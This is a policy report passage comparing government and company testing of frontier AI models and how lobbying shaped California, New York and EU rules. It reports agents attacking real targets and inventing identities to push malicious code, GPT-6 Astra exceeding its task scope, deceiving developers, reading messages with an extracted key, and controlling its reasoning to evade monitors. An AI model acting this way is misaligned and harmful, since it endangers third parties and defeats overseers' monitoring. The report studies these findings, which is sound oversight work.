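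The company must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the model first, so the EU rules don't prevent a release that the company has misjudged, although they may shorten the time before someone corrects the mistake.

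Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access to the model or its source code. It can use this power when a company's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, but not for routine inspections.

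Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to provide access for an evaluation. A developer therefore can't simply stop cooperating, as it can with AISI or CAISI.

By December 2026 the Commission had held these enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them. Meanwhile the regime depends mainly on how well companies evaluate their own models and how honestly they report.

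### Assessment before public release in China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in 2023. Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to include a general chatbot. Providers of these services must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

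TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, allows the provider to run the assessment itself or hire a third party. The provider then applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration. The national authority publishes lists of the services that have completed the process and counted 302 by the end of 2024. Article 19 of the Measures also lets officials inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms.

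TC260-003 sets unusually precise pass marks. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% of those items must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

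The tests cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services where reliability is especially important, such as medical advice.

Of the four governments, China's has the most direct control over release, but much of its testing is about what a model says. TC260-003 tells providers to pay attention to the possible use of AI in making malware or biological weapons, but its numerical pass marks apply only to content and training data. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a political event could meet them and still help a trained biologist with a dangerous experiment, which is the kind of risk most frontier evaluations measure.

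The content rules are also a form of political control, because officials have written their own political priorities into the test. The Measures don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so the assessment wouldn't cover an incident during internal testing, like the one at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Money, staff and legal powers

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) calls CAISSI "tiny" and reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. AISI says it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees that year, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. The Commission also invited bids that year for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, including evaluations.

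| | UK AISI | CAISI/CAISSI | EU AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | AI Act | 2023 Interim Measures |
| Who usually tests | AISI | The centre, sometimes with other agencies | The developer and evaluators it appoints | The provider or a third party it hires |
| Money | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About €9 million tendered in 2025 for outside help | Providers bear the cost of assessments |
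| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | "Tiny" | Over 125 across the whole office (2025) | Spread across national and local offices |
| Can compel access | No | No | Yes, through an investigation | Yes, through an inspection |
| Power over release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model after release | Controls entry to the public market |
| Penalties for developers | None | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Warnings, orders to correct faults, suspension of the service |

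The sums aren't fully comparable, because the AI Office and the Chinese authorities leave most of the testing to companies. Still, AISI has the largest known testing budget but no legal power. The EU has strong powers but must pay outsiders for some of the expertise it needs to use them.

CAISSI's budget looks especially small compared with the cost of company testing. OpenAI spent 200,000 chip-hours on one part of its jailbreak search for Astra. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour, that would cost $300,000, or 3% of CAISSI's annual budget. Developers may supply some of the computing power for government tests, but then the government depends on them for computing power as well as access.

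### Access that can be withdrawn

In September 2026 AISI lost access to some of the models it most needed to test. According to The Indian Express, AISI published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

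AISI could have tested the public versions of these models after launch, like any customer, but that would have been too late to influence the decision to release them.

The restriction lasted only a few weeks. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

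In this case, the US government reportedly asked the companies to hold back, whereas the usual worry about voluntary testing is that a company with something to hide will refuse. AISI needs the developer's consent and, in practice, Washington's. More funding would not have solved the problem. A British law compelling access might have helped, but a company caught between that law and an American request might have delayed its launch in Britain.

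The American government has more influence over developers than its voluntary agreements suggest. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Bloomberg reported that it blocked the company from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Developers may therefore not feel free to refuse a nominally voluntary test. This pressure probably improves the government's access to models, but without a published rule, officials are also free to treat companies differently.

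### Too little time, and tests that are too narrow

The Code of Practice suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days (about four weeks), while Executive Order 14409 sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. Neither figure guarantees a good evaluation, but a minimum protects evaluators from companies that want to rush them.

A bigger weakness of the order is that it covers only cyber capabilities. Even a perfect test under it would not show whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and might not reveal the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. CAISI's other agreements fill part of this gap, since its tests also cover biological and chemical weapons.

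AI agents are difficult to evaluate, and any evaluator, public or private, would need better tests even if it had full legal powers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even in a task as simple as booking a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

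The public also sees little of what government evaluators find. According to the Congressional Research Service, CAISI's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing research. The EU's Code asks companies to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. China publishes a list of services that complete the filing process, but the list doesn't show by how much each service passed.

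### AISI's agents on the live internet

Government testers can cause the same kind of harm as company testers. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cyber evaluation 122 times across seven frontier models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

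In the most serious case, according to Business Standard, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the change, and edited its earlier messages after someone publicly called out the activity. A human reviewer rejected the code.

Agents also sent real people messages and files intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left login details on the coding site GitHub, and other agents found and used them in later runs. In a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), AISI said the attempts had failed and that, to the best of its knowledge, no real-world harm had resulted.

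AISI's own choices made the incident more likely. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match the tools of a real attacker, and had disabled some of the developers' safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its account of the institute's report that staff had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. This left the isolation of the test environment as one of the few remaining protections, and it did not stop the agents from using their internet access to reach real targets.

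The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the incident on 28 July, three days after the runs started, and contained it within about an hour. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers, which is better than learning of an attack from the victim, and did so sooner than OpenAI did in the much larger attack on Hugging Face. But like OpenAI, AISI gave powerful models dangerous tasks without watching them closely enough to stop them in time.

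AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for about two months. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 1 October it announced it could resume most of its evaluation work. Developers kept releasing models while AISI made these changes. AISI cannot delay a launch, so a pause in its testing can leave a new model with one fewer independent check.

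## What company and government tests of the same models have shown

Both the developer and a government body have published test results for a few AI models. GPT-6 Astra is the best documented of these, and OpenAI and AISI reached opposite conclusions about it on one important question.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its task

In its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and cites several tests. In one, which OpenAI built after the attack on Hugging Face, the model is given extremely difficult hacking problems, with an easier target nearby that it has no permission to touch. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. In another test, the model meets a barrier during office work, such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way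 around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

AISI had access to Astra before release and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. It switched off the model's cyber classifiers and put it in a simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generated all the output from Astra's tools, so it could not reach any real systems.

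Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Both testers may be right, because a model could learn to leave one sort of target alone and still attack another. OpenAI's forbidden target was part of the test's own infrastructure, as in the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. AISI based its test on attacks against open-source projects, the kind its own agents had attempted in July. AISI's figure also depends partly on skill, because a less capable model may try an attack and fail to complete it. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than Sol, so skill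 probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The wording of the task strongly affected the results. In earlier AISI results that OpenAI included in the system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below the later 29.2%. Help Net Security's article does not explain the difference, which could come from changes to the test or to what AISI counted as an attack.

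Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so AISI's evidence favours Astra on this point.

The main weakness of AISI's test is that Astra often considered whether its environment was a simulation, so it may have attacked because it believed nobody could get hurt. That belief would not make Astra safe, since models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions.

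OpenAI knew about AISI's early results before it released Astra, and it relied on classifiers and monitoring to block such attacks. It has not attributed any change in the release to AISI's findings. The findings appear in the system card but not in the seven points of the safety overview, so readers of the overview alone will get a more favourable impression.

AISI and OpenAI also both found that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than Sol can, which may help it evade monitors. AISI measured success rates of 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. OpenAI measured 60.9% and 16.1% for reasoning of moderate length.

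### A test that only OpenAI could run

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. Another AI model simulated their tools' responses, and a monitor graded what Astra and Sol did.

The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. Astra had fewer serious flags overall, but the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for login credentials.

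AISI could not have run this test without OpenAI's private conversations and code. Using real data also made it harder for Astra to recognise the test. Astra showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 41% of samples at one setting in Apollo Research's tests. A judge model told to pick out the original ending chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

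However, outsiders cannot check the flags. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and it reports that Astra's reveal less than Sol's. Astra could therefore have been flagged less partly because it is harder to read, although OpenAI's other tests also found it better behaved. An outside reviewer with access to the same records could check a sample of the models' actions directly.

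### The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and visit websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked, and CAISI later attacked the released product.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, they would have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

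OpenAI says its work with the two government bodies included rapid feedback to resolve vulnerabilities. This is the clearest case here of a government tester finding a defect that the developer had missed, and of the developer then acting on it. But CAISI attacked the product after its release, so customers had already been using a flawed version. The account is also OpenAI's own, and the company benefits from publicising a successful collaboration.

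Broader evidence indicates that safeguards have improved while governments have been testing them. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Developers also had their own reasons to improve these safeguards, so not all of the improvement can be credited to AISI.

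### Claude Mythos Preview and the hacking tests

A government tester can give the same test to models from competing companies, whereas OpenAI's card mostly compares Astra with earlier OpenAI models. On the expert-level part of AISI's set of 95 hacking tasks, the average scores were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These comparisons help officials see how quickly hacking skills are spreading between companies, but they do not show whether Anthropic judged its own model correctly or had adequate safeguards.

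AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a deliberately planted way in. It spent five months on the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published in December 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, and Sol never completed the test.

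But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI set up the test incorrectly, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, although they still had no login details. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned that the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

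OpenAI, AISI and the private tester Irregular all found that GPT-6 Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. OpenAI's experts saw more success against strong defences than Irregular did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. Astra's perfect results on AISI's simulated network do not contradict its failures in Irregular's tests, which used real software and hardware.

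AISI published its results about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI's point about the risk to the public is reasonable, but it does not contradict AISI's findings about the model's abilities.

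Company and government tests have also both found that some models attack real systems during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported such incidents in the month before AISI disclosed its own, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The incidents differ because OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment before attacking Hugging Face, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

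| Model and question | Company's finding | Government's finding | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: does it stay in scope? | Better than Sol | Completed more out-of-scope attacks than Sol | None attributed to AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra: can it control its written reasoning? | Much better than Sol | Much better than Sol | Released with monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra: how well can it hack? | Critical | Completed AISI's hardest network test | Released before AISI's December result |
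| ChatGPT Agent: is it secure? | Released after internal testing | Two new flaws | Feedback led to fixes after release |

### Why the results differ

Test design explains much of the disagreement about Astra's scope. Even the way a tester scores refusals can change a result. In OpenAI's evaluation, Astra scored 56% on SecureBio's virology questions, or 63% counting refusals as correct. SecureBio excluded refusals and got 58%.

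The outside testers had limited time and access. AISI did not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent. OpenAI ran such tests on a copy of its own systems and found that Astra could sometimes sabotage those systems without triggering the most urgent alert to the security team. Apollo could not see Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5.

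Testing with an outsider's access can also reveal problems that affect other outside users. AISI found that OpenAI's interface for users did not always provide summaries of Astra's reasoning, and that up to 80% were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. A customer who relied on those summaries to monitor the model would have had the same problem.

CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent succeeded because its team knew about both conventional hacking and AI agents. A company could hire people with the same skills, so the case does not show that only a government could have done the testing.

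The effect of independence is harder to isolate. OpenAI's results were not consistently more favourable than those of outsiders, as they would be if a conflict of interest determined them. They were more favourable on Astra's scope but not on its reasoning, and OpenAI rated Astra's hacking Critical even though Irregular's evidence was more mixed. Independence may have had more effect on how the testers presented their findings. AISI wrote a separate report on Astra's simulated attacks, while OpenAI left them out of its overview.

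We cannot tell from these cases whether governments or companies are better testers in general, because nobody assigned models to testers at random. Governments tend to test the models that worry them most, and until recently companies could decide which models to share. A high rate of defects in government tests might therefore reflect the choice of models rather than better testing.

Testers also choose what to publish. The UK AI Security Institute has published separate evaluations of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and a few other models, but its website does not cover all its tests. Most of CAISI's results are not public. The public may never learn of a government test that found nothing or a warning that a company ignored. No one can tell whether OpenAI would eventually have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent on its own.

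### Who should run the tests

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to verify. The paper recommends that governments take a direct part in safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need deep access to the model. Private firms under public supervision could handle simpler tests and audits of companies' governance and security.

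CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent somewhat supports this, because a government team used its early access to understand the system and then found serious flaws. By the paper's criteria, a public body should also be involved in OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks, because the replay uses sensitive data and outsiders cannot easily verify it. But AISI and CAISI have no power to demand the data. The paper describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well the audits work, so it cannot show that public auditors find more defects.

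In their January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors working under public oversight. Private testers clearly have the skills for some of this work. Irregular, for example, used Astra to find previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Oversight would matter because a private tester without legal backing has to accept the time and access a company offers. Apollo had three days with Astra. AISI, a public body, also ran short of time, so public testing does not solve this problem without a right to adequate access.

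*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) objects that supporters of government testing assume, without showing, that governments can do it. CAISI has shown some ability. AISI's record is mixed. It designed a revealing test of Astra, but it also let agents attack real targets in July and made a mistake in setting up Zero Energy. Companies should have to meet the same standard. OpenAI did not notice for a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

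In these cases, OpenAI was best placed to study how Astra behaves in its own employees' daily work, and AISI was best placed to compare competing companies' models. If a public rule reserved all deep-access testing for companies alone or governments alone, some of this evidence would be lost.

### Secret test sets

Whoever runs a test, the model may have been trained on its questions. A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI suspected this had happened with one of Astra's hacking tests. Developers may also train a model to do well on a published test while neglecting related skills. Keeping the questions secret makes both problems less likely, and a government can keep them secret from every developer.

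Secrecy can also introduce errors, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in a simulation reported in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. They modelled six AI companies competing for customers over 40 monthly rounds. Each company's model had a level of ability in six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. Thirteen tests weighted these areas differently, and each group of customers needed a different mix of abilities.

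The researchers measured the gap between a model's test score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that test. They then compared public tests with secret ones, whose questions weighted the six areas somewhat differently. When AI models made the companies' decisions, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 tests and widened on three. With simple decision rules, it narrowed on nine and widened on four.

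A simplified example with two abilities shows how a secret test can make the gap wider. Suppose a model scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning, and a public medical test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35. The model's score is:

(0.5 × 0.65) + (0.8 × 0.35) = 0.605

If the secret version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.65, although the model has not improved and its users are no more satisfied. If the public score already overstated the model's quality, the secret score overstates it more. In the simulation, this happened on tests of clinical and legal reasoning because companies had invested more in reasoning than in knowledge. When the secret tests used the same weights as the public ones, no test consistently had a wider gap.

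Dave and colleagues chose the abilities, weights and customer needs themselves, and they present the result as a hypothesis to test on real benchmarks. Their simulation measures customer satisfaction and leaves out the internal tests that companies use to make release decisions. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the more serious error would be a score that is too low. A dangerous model could get such a score if a secret biology test gave too much weight to skills the model lacked. An evaluator can reduce that risk by having outside experts check the secret questions against the published description of what the test measures.

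## How lobbying changes evaluation rules before they become law

A law on AI testing usually goes through several drafts, and companies can try to change each one. They can influence which problems legislators work on, supply evidence, propose amendments, and ask for higher thresholds or later start dates. They can also ask a higher level of government to bar lower levels from making their own rules (preemption).

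This process is easiest to see in California, where the texts and official analyses of two bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, are public, along with some of the companies' letters. These documents show what changed and sometimes who asked for it. They can't establish whether a change was regulatory capture, because that also depends on whether it left the public worse off.

### Setting the agenda

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting. Companies do this by steering officials towards some problems and away from others, or by getting them to adopt the industry's standards as the default. Advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Most interviewees did not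 think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but many worried about how much influence the companies had.

The study records what informed people believed at the time, and it doesn't measure how often each method worked. The researchers interviewed nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and they finished before the main fight over SB 1047.

One default in that bill came from industry. The bill required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" describing how they would test for catastrophic risks and reduce them. In a July 2024 letter to a California legislator, Anthropic (2024) called such protocols broadly similar in spirit to the safety frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. SB 53 later made a published framework its central requirement, and it lets companies include the information required for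 a transparency report in a system card instead of publishing a separate report.

When a legislature starts from the companies' frameworks, the public benefits somewhat because companies have already tried the approach and know it can work. But the legislature may not seriously consider other designs, such as a common test with a pass mark set by the state.

Opponents of SB 1047 wanted legislators to focus on how the bill could harm innovation. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor, that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken America's lead in technology.

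In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles and found that the most common argument for industry-friendly policy was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of them. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Overall, they counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, which they sorted into 27 types.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and those 249 instances are not 249 cases of it. They took 25 of the articles from a collection that members of their group had compiled on the subject, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, so the results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Two people coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.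 They had initially chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list of mechanisms also includes breaking existing laws, which a company can do without influencing any policymaker.

### Supplying the evidence

Officials often know less about AI than the companies they want to regulate. Companies could use this advantage to flood agencies with technical material that nobody else can check.

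*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial written comments to US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules or requests for information about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but they cited less evidence than most other groups, and the sources they cited were mostly websites. In comments of the same length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times.

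Self-citation was common in every group, not just among businesses. 38 organisations accounted for 55% of it, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. However, citation counts do not measure the quality of the sources, and the study did not test whether the comments changed any rule. It also could not cover what companies tell officials in private. In AI testing, the most valuable information is often an unpublished result that only the developer has, and a company can influence a rule by withholding it.

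Earlier research reviewed in the paper is mixed on how much comments matter. Some studies found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. But in an analysis of 854 rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Amending SB 1047

SB 1047 initially gave the state a strong role. It would have created a Frontier Model Division, and the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed required developers to consider the division's guidance. An Assembly committee then proposed outside audits starting in 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*.

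In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for large changes. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over inadequate precautions before anyone had been hurt. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best way to test for catastrophic risks, and that officials who had never built a frontier model might require the wrong tests. It had spent months writing its own framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product.

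Anthropic proposed that each company decide what went into its protocol. The state would step in if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a poor protocol would count against the company in court.

The letter also said that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage these risks, so it was not just a plea for weak rules. But its solution relies heavily on fear of lawsuits, which come after the harm, and the damage may be far greater than the company can pay for.

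Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause one. Fines would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and moved its most important duties to an existing state agency. Developers had to record their specific tests before releasing a model, rather than before training it.

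There is good evidence of influence in this case. Anthropic had asked for the division to be abolished and enforcement to be narrowed, and had complained that developers could not describe every test before a training run lasting months. Wiener said that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass.

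None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had suggested that companies were trying to achieve regulatory capture through the structure of government. Within six months, a developer had helped remove a proposed regulator. Whether that harmed the public depends on how good the regulator would have been, which nobody can know now.

Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. The legislature kept the 72-hour limit for reporting a safety incident, which Anthropic wanted extended to 15 days, and the audit rules became stricter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to "annually retain a third-party auditor" from January 2026, two years earlier than the June proposal would have. The August amendments also turned the state's guidance for auditors into binding rules. In a second letter, sent after the amendments, Anthropic (2024) listed the mandatory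 audits and the binding rules among its remaining concerns.

Under the final text's new limits on fines, a developer that skipped its audit without causing harm or an imminent threat would not have been fined, although the attorney general could still have asked a court to order compliance.

The changes won Anthropic's cautious favour, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

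California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The bill's opponents wanted a veto, but that doesn't prove they changed his mind.

### How the audits disappeared from SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. It required developers to publish their safety protocols and report on each new model, but set no standard for either.

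The expert group had recommended third-party assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, describes an amendment "requiring developers to undergo annual third-party audits" of whether they followed their own protocols. The requirement would start in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), says the bill had since been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The first change it lists is "omitting the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030".

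A less noticeable change affected what companies must disclose about outside testing. The July version required them to publish "the time and extent of predeployment access" they gave a third party, and any constraints on the assessment or on what the third party could disclose. In September the committee summarised the duty as reporting "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

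That difference matters when judging a test as short as Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra. Under the July wording, a developer would have had to publish the number of days and the restrictions on the evaluator. The September wording seems to let it report that an outside evaluator took part without giving either. The committee describes the new disclosure rules as simpler, but a sentence about access takes a company very little effort to write, so it is hard to see what the public gained.

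The bill also stopped requiring companies to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally. Companies instead send confidential summaries to a state emergency office. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so outsiders have good reason to want more information about internal use. The summaries at least give the state some of that information, and confidentiality may encourage companies to be more candid.

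Some changes made the bill stricter. The July version required a developer to write, implement and publish its protocol, and the September version also required the developer to comply with it. The bill also lowered its threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The committee's wording is strong evidence that the audits were removed because of opposition, but the committee doesn't name the group that asked for their removal. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it.

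SB 53 resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposals in several ways. Companies write their own frameworks, the state mainly enforces honesty and transparency, and developers have 15 days to report most incidents. The resemblance may reflect lasting influence from Anthropic, but it doesn't prove it. The bill's documented source is the expert group's report, and others could have arrived at the same ideas.

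### New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, much like SB 1047, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

The amended law drops the ban and relies on published frameworks and reports. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is much stricter than California's. It also created an office to oversee developers.

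Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, and Hochul negotiated the changes. She also had her own reason to copy California, since companies can follow one set of rules more easily than two. Similar wording in two states is therefore weak evidence that lobbyists were responsible for it in both.

The EU's Code of Practice went through three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Birhane and colleagues write that the Code, drafted with industry participation, was "diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional. The successive versions support part of this claim. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider, and the final Code requires signatories to assess four risks, none of which is large-scale discrimination.

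Model developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the Code's drafting groups, and Google and Meta criticised the drafts in public. Industry influence is therefore likely, but this evidence doesn't show which company, if any, secured this change.

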